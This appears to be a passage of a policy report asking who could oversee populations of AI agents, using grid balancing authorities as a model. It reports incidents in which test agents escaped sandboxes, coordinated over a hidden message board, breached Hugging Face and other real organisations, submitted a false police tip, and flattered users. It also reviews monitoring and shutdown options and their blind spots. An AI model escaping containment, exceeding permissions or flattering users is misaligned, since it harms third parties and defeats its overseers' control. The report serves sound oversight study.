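# Who could act as a balancing authority for populations of AI agents?

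## How does a power grid contain devices that act in unison?

A balancing authority is responsible for keeping electricity supply, demand and exchanges in balance within one area, in real time. The United States has more than 60, according to the US Department of Energy's *How it Works*, and most are utilities or regional grid operators. Balancing authorities watch the system from second to second and keep spare generation ready. When supply runs short, they can order utilities to cut customers off.

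An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a company's payment account, to take actions over many steps with limited human input. The model provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and gives it permissions. A few providers serve many deployers, so at any moment large numbers of agents with unrelated owners are running on one model or on a few similar ones. Together, these agents make up an agent population. Nobody acts as a balancing authority for agent populations, and it is not obvious who could or whether anyone should.

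Grid operators already face a version of this problem with machines much simpler than AI agents. A device fleet is a set of appliances, chargers or batteries that follow the same signal or software. Each device is tiny and has its own owner, and no owner intends to affect the grid. But if a cheap tariff starts at midnight, every charger set to wait for it switches on at once. The *DER/CER Visibility and Access Roadmap* (2026) from NESO, the company that operates Great Britain's electricity system, reports that many devices responded at once to the same tariff or price, demand jumped in large steps, and the grid's frequency swung significantly.

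### Who answers for what

North America has four separate grids, called interconnections, in the East, the West, Texas and Quebec. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each as one large machine in which all the generators turn together. The machine's speed is the frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When customers take more power than the generators supply, the machine slows and the frequency falls. When they take less, it rises. Frequency is practically the same everywhere on an interconnection, so an operator can judge the condition of the whole system from a single meter.

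Texas and Quebec each have one balancing authority. The East and the West have many, and metered high-voltage tie-lines connect each area to its neighbours. Each balancing authority is responsible for its own area. A reliability coordinator above them monitors a wide area and can direct the balancing authorities in an emergency.

A separate body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the reliability standards, which a 2005 law made enforceable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, sometimes with conditions. In 2017, for example, FERC approved the second version of BAL-002, the standard on recovering from a sudden loss, but told NERC to change how it treated extensions to the 15-minute recovery period. NERC adopted a third version in August 2018, and FERC approved it that September.

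No government owns the regional grid operators that balance much of the country. The US Department of Energy notes that they have no enforcement authority of their own over power stations or lines. When one of them tells a utility to cut load, the order has force because of mandatory standards that NERC and its regional bodies enforce.

### Area control error

Each balancing authority steers by one number, its area control error (ACE), which it measures in megawatts (MW). Without a small correction for meter error, and another that only the Western Interconnection uses, the formula is:

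ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B(FA − FS)

- NIA is actual net interchange, the total power flowing over the area's tie-lines at this moment. Flow out of the area counts as positive and flow in as negative.
- NIS is scheduled net interchange, the flow that the area has agreed to with its neighbours, with the same signs.
- FA is the actual frequency in Hz.
- FS is the scheduled frequency, normally 60 Hz.
- B is the area's frequency bias, the amount of power it owes the interconnection when frequency moves, in MW per 0.1 Hz. It is a negative number, because output should go up when frequency goes down. The 10 converts it to MW per Hz.

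The first bracket measures how far the area's exchanges are from the agreed amounts. The rest of the formula is the area's share of the common duty to keep frequency steady.

Take a hypothetical case. An area has no exchanges scheduled, and the interconnection is running at exactly 60 Hz. Then 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts (kW) each start together, which adds 700 MW of demand. Suppose that generators and motors across the whole interconnection respond with 1,000 MW for every 0.1 Hz of change. The frequency then falls by 0.07 Hz, to 59.93 Hz. The area's own share of that response is 200 MW per 0.1 Hz, so B = −200, and the area covers 140 MW of the surge itself. The remaining 560 MW flows in from the neighbours. Its ACE is:

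ACE = (−560 − 0) − 10 × (−200) × (59.93 − 60.00) = −560 − 140 = −700 MW

That is exactly the imbalance its chargers caused.

One of the neighbours, with a bias of −300, responds to the same fall in frequency with 210 MW, all of which leaves over its tie-lines. Its first bracket is +210, its frequency obligation is also 210, and its ACE is therefore zero. If its control system used only tie-line flows, it would register 210 MW of unscheduled exports and turn its generators down just when the system needed them. The frequency term prevents this, so the neighbour keeps helping. ACE therefore shows both that there is an imbalance and which balancing authority must correct it. Because every customer and generator is inside the metered boundary of some balancing authority, there is always an authority responsible for an imbalance.

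The match is this exact only because the example sets B equal to the area's true response. Real operators use an estimate. If the area really responded with 150 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the interconnection's total stayed the same, it would cover 105 MW, draw 595 MW, and have an ACE of −735 MW. The error is small and does not change who has to act.

An area can be responsible for generating more power even when the interconnection as a whole has slightly too much. NERC gives the example of an area that has bought 300 MW and is taking 310 MW while the frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz. With a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, its ACE is −5 MW, so it should generate more. Its own shortfall of 10 MW is larger than the 5 MW it would otherwise cut to help lower the frequency.

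ACE does not show what caused an imbalance. In the charger case, the operator sees an ACE of −700 MW but not the chargers causing it, and it can start correcting without finding them first.

### From the first seconds to the last resort

For roughly the first 12 seconds, the heavy spinning parts of the generators give up some of their stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Within a few seconds, the governors also respond. A governor is a speed control on a generator, like cruise control in a car, and it reacts to the frequency it senses locally, without instructions. A typical setting would bring a generator to full output for a 3 Hz error. In the charger case, the error is 0.07 Hz, so a 500 MW generator would add about 12 MW. Many small contributions like this, together with motors that slow down and draw less power, stop the fall. The frequency then stays at 59.93 Hz, below the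 normal 60 Hz, until somebody supplies the missing power.

Over the next ten minutes or so, the balancing authority's computers recalculate ACE at least every six seconds and signal generators to adjust their output to bring it back toward zero. As the area raises its own output by 700 MW, the frequency rises and the neighbours' governors automatically reduce their generators' output. The extra 700 MW comes from reserves. Spinning reserves are generators already running with capacity to spare, and non-spinning reserves are units that can start up. Both must deliver within 10 minutes, while supplemental reserves take between 10 and 30. Over the following hours, the operator replaces the reserves it has used so that it is ready for the next event.

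The version of BAL-002 now in force, NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, sets a deadline for a balancing authority that suffers a large sudden loss to return its ACE to zero, or to its earlier value if that was negative. The authority must also keep reserves at least equal to its most severe single contingency, the biggest loss that one failure could cause. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (2015), a draft of the previous version, defines the terms. It allows 15 minutes for recovery and up to 90 more to rebuild the reserves, and it lists event sizes of 900 MW in the East, 800 MW in Texas, and 500 MW in the West and in Quebec.

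The standard grades failures by the share of the required recovery that the authority achieved in time, but it contains no fines. Recovering at least 90% but less than 100% is a "lower" violation, 80 to 90% is moderate, 70 to 80% is high, and anything under 70% is severe. Suppose a 700 MW power station fails in the West when the authority's ACE is zero, and the ACE is still at −105 MW when the 15 minutes run out. The authority has recovered 85% of the loss, which is a moderate violation.

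The 100,000 chargers might never trigger the recovery deadline, because under the definitions the recovery period begins when "the resource output begins to decline", and a surge in demand takes no generator off the system. NERC's other limits on ACE still apply whatever the cause, but the strictest deadline was clearly written for failures of big power stations. The exemptions reflect the same assumption, since an authority does not have to meet the deadline if several failures together exceed its most severe single contingency. That seems reasonable for power stations, which mostly fail one at a time. A device fleet is harder to plan for this way, because 100,000 devices that seem independent can act in unison.

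If reserves are not enough, the operator moves through three levels of energy emergency alert. According to the US Department of Energy, the balancing authority declares these alerts, but under NERC's standard the reliability coordinator does. At level 1, the balancing authority calls on every available source of power, whatever it costs. At level 2, it typically cuts off large industrial customers whose contracts allow it and asks the public to use less. At level 3, it orders utilities to shed load, which means disconnecting customers who have not agreed to be cut off, and tells each utility how much to shed. Utilities usually rotate these cuts between neighbourhoods and spare circuits that serve hospitals and water treatment plants.

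In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas knocked out a large amount of generation. The grid's frequency dropped, which caused more generators to go offline. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to cut customers off in rotation over three days. Without such an order, the frequency can keep falling and generators can keep going offline until the entire grid fails, and a full blackout lasts much longer than a rotating one.

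Relays back up the operators as a last resort. These automatic switches disconnect a predefined block of customers when the frequency falls to a preset value. NERC describes them acting within seconds or fractions of a second, far too fast for a control room to be involved, so people have to decide beforehand whom to cut off and at what frequency.

### Rules in the device itself

A government can also regulate the devices that cause the surge, as the UK has done for car chargers. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require each charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. The rule covers private chargers, at homes and workplaces, sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022, and the Office for Product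 Safety and Standards enforces it, according to the government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations: electric vehicle smart charge points*.

If the hypothetical fleet's 700 MW of demand is spread evenly over 600 seconds, it arrives at about 70 MW a minute. Over 1,800 seconds, the rate falls to about 23 MW a minute. Generators under dispatch can follow ramps like these, so governors and neighbouring areas have much less to absorb. Generators must still supply the full 700 MW once all the devices are on.

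The delay is appealing largely because it needs no central monitoring or communication between chargers. But owners can cancel it, and if one in ten did so at the same moment, demand would still jump by 70 MW. Chargers also skip the delay when they are providing a fast-response service to the grid, because a random wait would make the response too slow. A consultation draft, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), would replace the 2021 rules and extend randomised delay to electric heating appliances and home batteries from the end of 2027.

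Random delay offers little protection against a company that can switch hundreds of thousands of devices from one control system, or against an intruder who gets into that system. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring these companies, which it calls large load controllers, under existing cyber regulation. A government factsheet of March 2026, *Large load controllers*, puts the threshold at 300 MW of smart appliances. This is measured by the rated capacity of everything the company could switch, regardless of how much it switches on a normal day. Intermediaries count as well if they can alter the control signals on the way and have the controller's permission to do so. In the committee debate of February 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that companies based abroad would fall under the rules if they provide essential services in the UK (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber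 Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

The factsheet describes a hypothetical attack on a company that manages 500 MW. Malware disables the company's control systems, demand drops all at once, and the frequency goes too high. Devices that all stop together can do as much harm as devices that all start together, as they do in the charger case.

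The bill would require a load controller only to protect its systems and report serious incidents. Organisations under the regime would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Reports on that timescale help investigators but come far too late for a grid operator responding to a change in frequency as it happens. The bill is not yet law, and the House of Lords is due to take it up again on 7 December 2026. Separately, Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* consultation proposes a licence for companies that control household devices, under regulations that the energy regulator expects by March 2027.

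### What operators cannot see

All these arrangements work better for power stations than for small devices behind customers' meters. Ofgem reported in *Enhancing asset visibility* (2025) that Britain's local network companies know of fewer than half of the small energy devices connected to their networks, despite existing rules on registering them. About three quarters of the country's distributed energy assets, which range from commercial batteries and small wind farms to rooftop solar panels and car chargers, share no operational data with NESO and take no part in its markets. Yet in one half-hour of May 2025, small wind and solar generators outside NESO's balancing market met 56% of national demand.

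Operators can still detect a surge within seconds from the grid's frequency, whoever caused it, but they lose the ability to predict it and to work out afterwards what went wrong. NESO's demand forecasts have become less accurate, so it buys more reserve, which customers pay for. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) factsheets list an "asset visibility installer obligation" among the measures in the government bill, which is now before Parliament.

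For household devices such as chargers, NESO expects to rely mostly on totals from the companies that manage them, and it regards real-time data on each device as generally inappropriate. Companies that responded to its consultation said that an operator needs to measure less of what devices do if they react to prices predictably.

### What an agent population might need

Grid operators keep device fleets within bounds by means of four things, each of which has a possible counterpart for AI agents:

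- Visibility is knowing what the whole population is doing soon enough to act on it. On the grid this mostly means totals, refreshed every few seconds.
- Reserves are capacity held ready to make up for a sudden loss or surge. For agents, that would be whatever can do their work when they stop.
- A means of graded curtailment is a way to reduce activity deliberately and by degrees, from slowing a part of it to stopping the whole. The grid's alert levels work like this, and so, more crudely, do the trading halts of stock exchanges.
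- Legal authority is a right in law to order curtailment, with a duty on others to obey.

The case for wanting these for agents rests on a structural resemblance to the grid, since an agent population has many owners but few models. Two agents on the same model, given similar instructions and faced with the same event, are likely to act similarly, even if their deployers have never heard of each other. Suppose a widely used supplier sends out a confusing notice about late deliveries, and thousands of purchasing agents on one model read it as a reason to cancel and reorder from a second supplier. Each decision looks sensible to the deployer, but together they flood the second supplier with orders. If the model provider then suspends the model, thousands of firms lose their purchasing agents in the same minute. Finding out how often anything like this happens requires checking the record of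 incidents.

The comparison is weak in that agents share no physical quantity that shifts when too many of them do the same thing, so an operator has no single meter to read. Agents also aren't divided into areas by metered boundaries. The deployer, the model provider, the company whose computers run the model and the website where the agent acts may be four different organisations in four countries, and no formula like ACE assigns the imbalance to one of them.

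## When AI agents have gone wrong, who noticed and who stopped them?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and cut the agents off without knowing whose they were. OpenAI, the only company that could have stopped all of the agents, took another week to work out that they were its own.

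### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They ran in sandboxes, environments meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents could still fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and also used it as a message board. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

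Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The times of the first and last actions against Hugging Face come from its own timeline, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs trade messages through Artifactory and reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team observes an agent doing this. |
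| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff trace the scan to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks Artifactory offline. Responders discover that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuild it, and let testing resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
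| 9 July, 02:28 | First action against Hugging Face. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action against Hugging Face, after its security team cuts network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. |
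| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

About 46 hours passed between the first command on Hugging Face's servers and the last action against the company. In that time, the agents ran code on 41 of its production server workers and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company caught the intrusion with software that uses a language model to pick out real signals from its security logs. It then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and went to the police. But it could only defend its own systems. It didn't know which model the agents were running on, so it couldn't ask the model's provider to shut them down.

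Other providers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events, with commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's involvement because its parameters are public.

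OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and its monitoring had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, well before the breach. Staff let the run continue after the first alert, and after the second they fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the tests within two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why it mattered that agents were messaging one another. Better visibility alone might therefore not have prevented the breach. A grid operator has a number to bring back to zero and a deadline for doing it, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether the activity was serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

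Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own stores. The full shutdown took ten days. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by 23 July, and ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down one more version it had missed.

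OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the breach to OpenAI's agents by comparing stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. Establishing whose agents were responsible took a week from the last action against Hugging Face, and depended on both companies having kept the evidence. On a power grid, by comparison, area control error shows within seconds which authority has to correct an imbalance.

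Early accounts mentioned only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure of roughly 700 comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all.

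These counts are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Their data is also missing a small part of the activity. Still, these problems are very unlikely to explain the difference between one or two agents and 700. METR also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so Hugging Face's defenders may not have ended the attack alone.

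### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company notified the victims on 27 July, but could reach only two of the three. Neither had noticed anything.

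The review also missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and is described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had held the record of it for about seven months when it discovered the case in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

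The quickest response in these cases came from a platform. In one of the three incidents from the July review, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal did not require knowing that an AI model had written the package or who was running the model.

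The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic reported milder behaviour on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on what Claude could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.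 It notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there falsely suggesting that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

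Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the false tip. Anthropic took more than two months of that time to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026).

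The spam mark probably prevented most of the possible harm. But it also left nobody at the department with a reason to look into the tip, so only the organisation that had caused it was likely to discover where it came from. The delay matters mostly because it suggests that many small errors could also go unnoticed, since each could look like ordinary junk to the website that received it.

By the end of August, Anthropic had added a real-time check. When a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The check should help with escapes from a closed test, but it is less clear that it would have caught the false tip, because the model's task already involved real web pages.

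### A campaign that the provider caught

Providers have sometimes noticed first. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detection. The report's account begins with the detection, so it does not show how long the attackers had already been active.

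Here the deployers were the attackers, so it mattered that the provider could act without their cooperation. Anthropic could connect activity across several accounts, while each victim could see only the attack on itself. Anthropic has continued to find abuse by customers, and its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Such reports include only the misuse Anthropic caught, so they can't show what share it misses.

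Anthropic caught outside spies using its customer accounts but took months to find break-ins by its own test models, probably because providers built their monitoring to watch customers. Anthropic ran the models in its cyber tests without the monitoring it applies to its public models, and OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on other uses of its models before July.

No provider in these cases had to switch off a model that its customers relied on. OpenAI reported no effect on its products, and Anthropic paused its own tests or banned the attackers' accounts. Even though stopping would not have disrupted customers, OpenAI's on-call staff decided against it on 27 June. A provider that had to cut off thousands of paying firms would have much stronger reasons to wait.

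### Agents with separate owners

The main argument for a balancing authority is that agents with different owners can cause harm together when they act alike. None of these incidents is an example. OpenAI ran every agent in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic or its testing partners ran the agents in the evaluations, and a single group directed the espionage campaign. The purchasing agents that flood a supplier with orders are still hypothetical.

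The Hugging Face breach offers some evidence that agents on the same model can converge on the same behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart ran into the same kind of obstacle, and many turned to the same workaround.

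But there are several reasons not to expect the same from customers' agents. The agents in the breach sent each other messages, whereas 100,000 chargers waiting for a cheap tariff do not. OpenAI had trained its research model while an earlier message board was in use, and training had rewarded such behaviour. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents, at most around 6%, joined the board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result comes from OpenAI's own experiments on this one test, and it is weak evidence about milder behaviour such as cancelling and reordering supplies.

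However, separate ownership would not necessarily keep agents from communicating. Some of OpenAI's agents shared results with other runs by posting them in public Hugging Face repositories, where anyone else's agents could also have read them.

The absence of any known case involving many owners' agents is some evidence that no large one has happened. If thousands of customers' agents had overwhelmed a company, it would probably have noticed, as Hugging Face did, even without knowing whose agents they were. Smaller cases could easily go unrecorded, because each deployer would see only one slightly odd decision by its own agent, and the affected company would see only a brief rise in activity. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in in its own test records, even though it didn't have to combine evidence from different owners. For now, the evidence better supports requiring somebody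 to look for such cases than giving anybody the power to shut down a whole agent population.

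## What can model providers see and stop?

An AI agent calls its model before almost every step, so the provider receives a running record of what the agents on its models are working on and can refuse an agent's next call. This makes providers the obvious candidates to look for agents with separate owners acting alike, although they see less of what agents do than their position suggests.

### One order, step by step

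Suppose one of the purchasing agents works for a furniture maker. It reads the supplier's confusing notice about late deliveries, cancels a timber order and places it with a second supplier. The furniture maker runs the agent with its own harness, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes as the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools.

1. The harness sends the provider a request containing the account key, the agent's instructions, the text of the notice and a list of tools.
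2. The provider's classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse, check the request. The model then returns a tool call, a line of text asking the harness to cancel the order.
3. The harness logs in to the first supplier's website with the furniture maker's password and cancels the order. The provider takes no part in this.
4. The harness copies the website's reply into its next request, and the cycle repeats until the second supplier confirms the new order.

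By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when customers use its models through its API, the interface for other companies' software. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI also collects account details, billing information and usage statistics. It could use these records to tell which customer paid for the agent, what the notice said, which tool call the model produced and how many calls the job took.

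The provider cannot see step 3. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes that a vendor observes only what crosses its API, and never the agent's tools or its actions outside. In step 4 the provider receives a report of the effect, because the harness passes on the website's reply. The provider could read that the second supplier accepted the order, but it would not learn that the supplier had then run out of timber, or that agents on other companies' models were placing the same order.

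The owner's purpose is also hard to infer from a log. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, so the provider would probably see an ordinary payment, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

A log also identifies an account, which may run thousands of agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term agent instance for one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and history. They propose giving each instance an ID and providing a way to link it to a legally responsible person or company, but note that IDs help only if other parties recognise them.

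For now, an affected company could trace an agent with the protocol that *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes. The company places distinctive content where it expects the agent to read it, then sends the content and a narrow time window to the model provider, which searches its logs for a matching call to find the account. Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents were attacking it, could have made this request to each provider. The protocol works only if the provider has kept the logs, and often it has not.

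### Traffic that providers cannot read

Suppose that 5,000 purchasing agents read the notice and four providers each serve a quarter of them. Each provider sees 1,250 agents placing orders, which might look like an ordinary busy morning. Cloud companies' monitoring tools have the same limit. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the tools from Amazon, Microsoft and Google each mainly monitor their own company's systems for running models, and none produces a record that customers can move from one vendor to another.

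A provider can count calls to its own models but not to other providers' models, so it does not know what share of all agents it serves. Agents also reach models by indirect routes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a program for finding unapproved agents on company computers, lists companies that resell many models through one interface, services that host open-weight models, and relays that offer a provider's API under another web address. A reseller that serves hundreds of deployers may look like one large customer to the provider.

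Other customers call the provider directly but do not let it keep their content. Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Its classifiers still check each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that these checks look at one interaction at a time, while some serious risks appear only across several. An example would be thousands of similar orders that are each innocent on their own.

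Anthropic tried to close this gap for its most capable models by requiring 30 days' data retention from 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and that larger campaigns become visible only across many requests. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out. Less than three months later, Anthropic relaxed the rule to let eligible customers go without retention for a limited time, until it has a replacement ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change a little, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default.

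Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which can store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. OpenAI is testing a similar system that sends it only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. These banks could do a lot of damage if their agents acted alike, but it is unclear whether the automated systems could detect a pattern across data that several customers store separately.

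OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. It has to notify the customer in writing first, so this would be more useful for investigating than for responding to a surge.

Losing the content of prompts may matter less to a balancing authority than to someone hunting for spies. Grid operators work mostly from totals, and providers can count and bill calls without keeping the prompts. A provider could therefore notice that traffic from purchasing firms had tripled in ten minutes, but it would need the content to learn that a badly worded notice was the cause.

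Deployers can also buy access to a provider's model through a cloud company. When they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, any retained data stays with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage rules still apply there, but it would presumably need the cloud company's help to search past traffic.

When other people run an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with it or shut it down. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and users can remove its safeguards. US congressman Ted Lieu co-authored the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. In an interview reproduced by his office in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" and said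 the bill as written would not affect them. If a provider cut off an agent population, some deployers might switch to open-weight models, and the provider could then no longer count their agents.

Even the traffic providers can read is becoming harder to monitor, because several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

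### From a rate limit to a shutdown

Providers have a wider choice of interventions than the phrase "kill switch" suggests:

| Intervention | What the provider does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps how many calls an account can make in a given time | Slows harmless work on the account just as much |
| Blocking a pattern of use | Refuses requests that match a description | Somebody has to recognise and describe the pattern first |
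| Suspending an account | Refuses all of one customer's calls | A reseller's account may serve hundreds of deployers |
| Disabling a capability | Removes one function, for some customers or all | Legitimate users lose it too |
| Returning to an earlier version | Replaces the current model with its predecessor | The predecessor's faults come back |
| Stopping the model | Refuses every call | Every deployer loses its agents at once |

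A uniform rate limit on each agent would mostly delay a surge. Suppose the 5,000 agents all read the notice in the same minute and each needs 20 model calls to move its order. At 40 calls a minute, each agent finishes in 30 seconds. If the providers cap every agent at four calls a minute, each takes five minutes, and the orders still reach the second supplier within about a minute of one another. To spread the orders out, the providers would have to cap the combined traffic of all the agents or give each agent a random wait, as UK law requires for electric car chargers. Still, five minutes might be long enough for the first supplier to correct its notice.

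Anthropic has shown that a provider can restrict a capability without withdrawing a model. Its Fable and Mythos models share the same underlying model, but Fable, the widely available version, has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A provider can also retire a whole function, as OpenAI did when it shut down its video generation API on 24 September 2026. OpenAI planned that closure and published a notice, so the example does not show how quickly it could do the same in an emergency.

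None of these measures reverses what an agent has already done. OpenAI warns companies that stopping an agent does not revoke its access, because ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service. If the provider refuses the next call, the furniture maker's harness still holds the suppliers' passwords, and any orders it has placed still stand. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled one timber order but not yet placed its replacement, the furniture maker is left without timber.

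### Two reversals

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

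OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

A newer case concerns agents more directly. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how it undid them:

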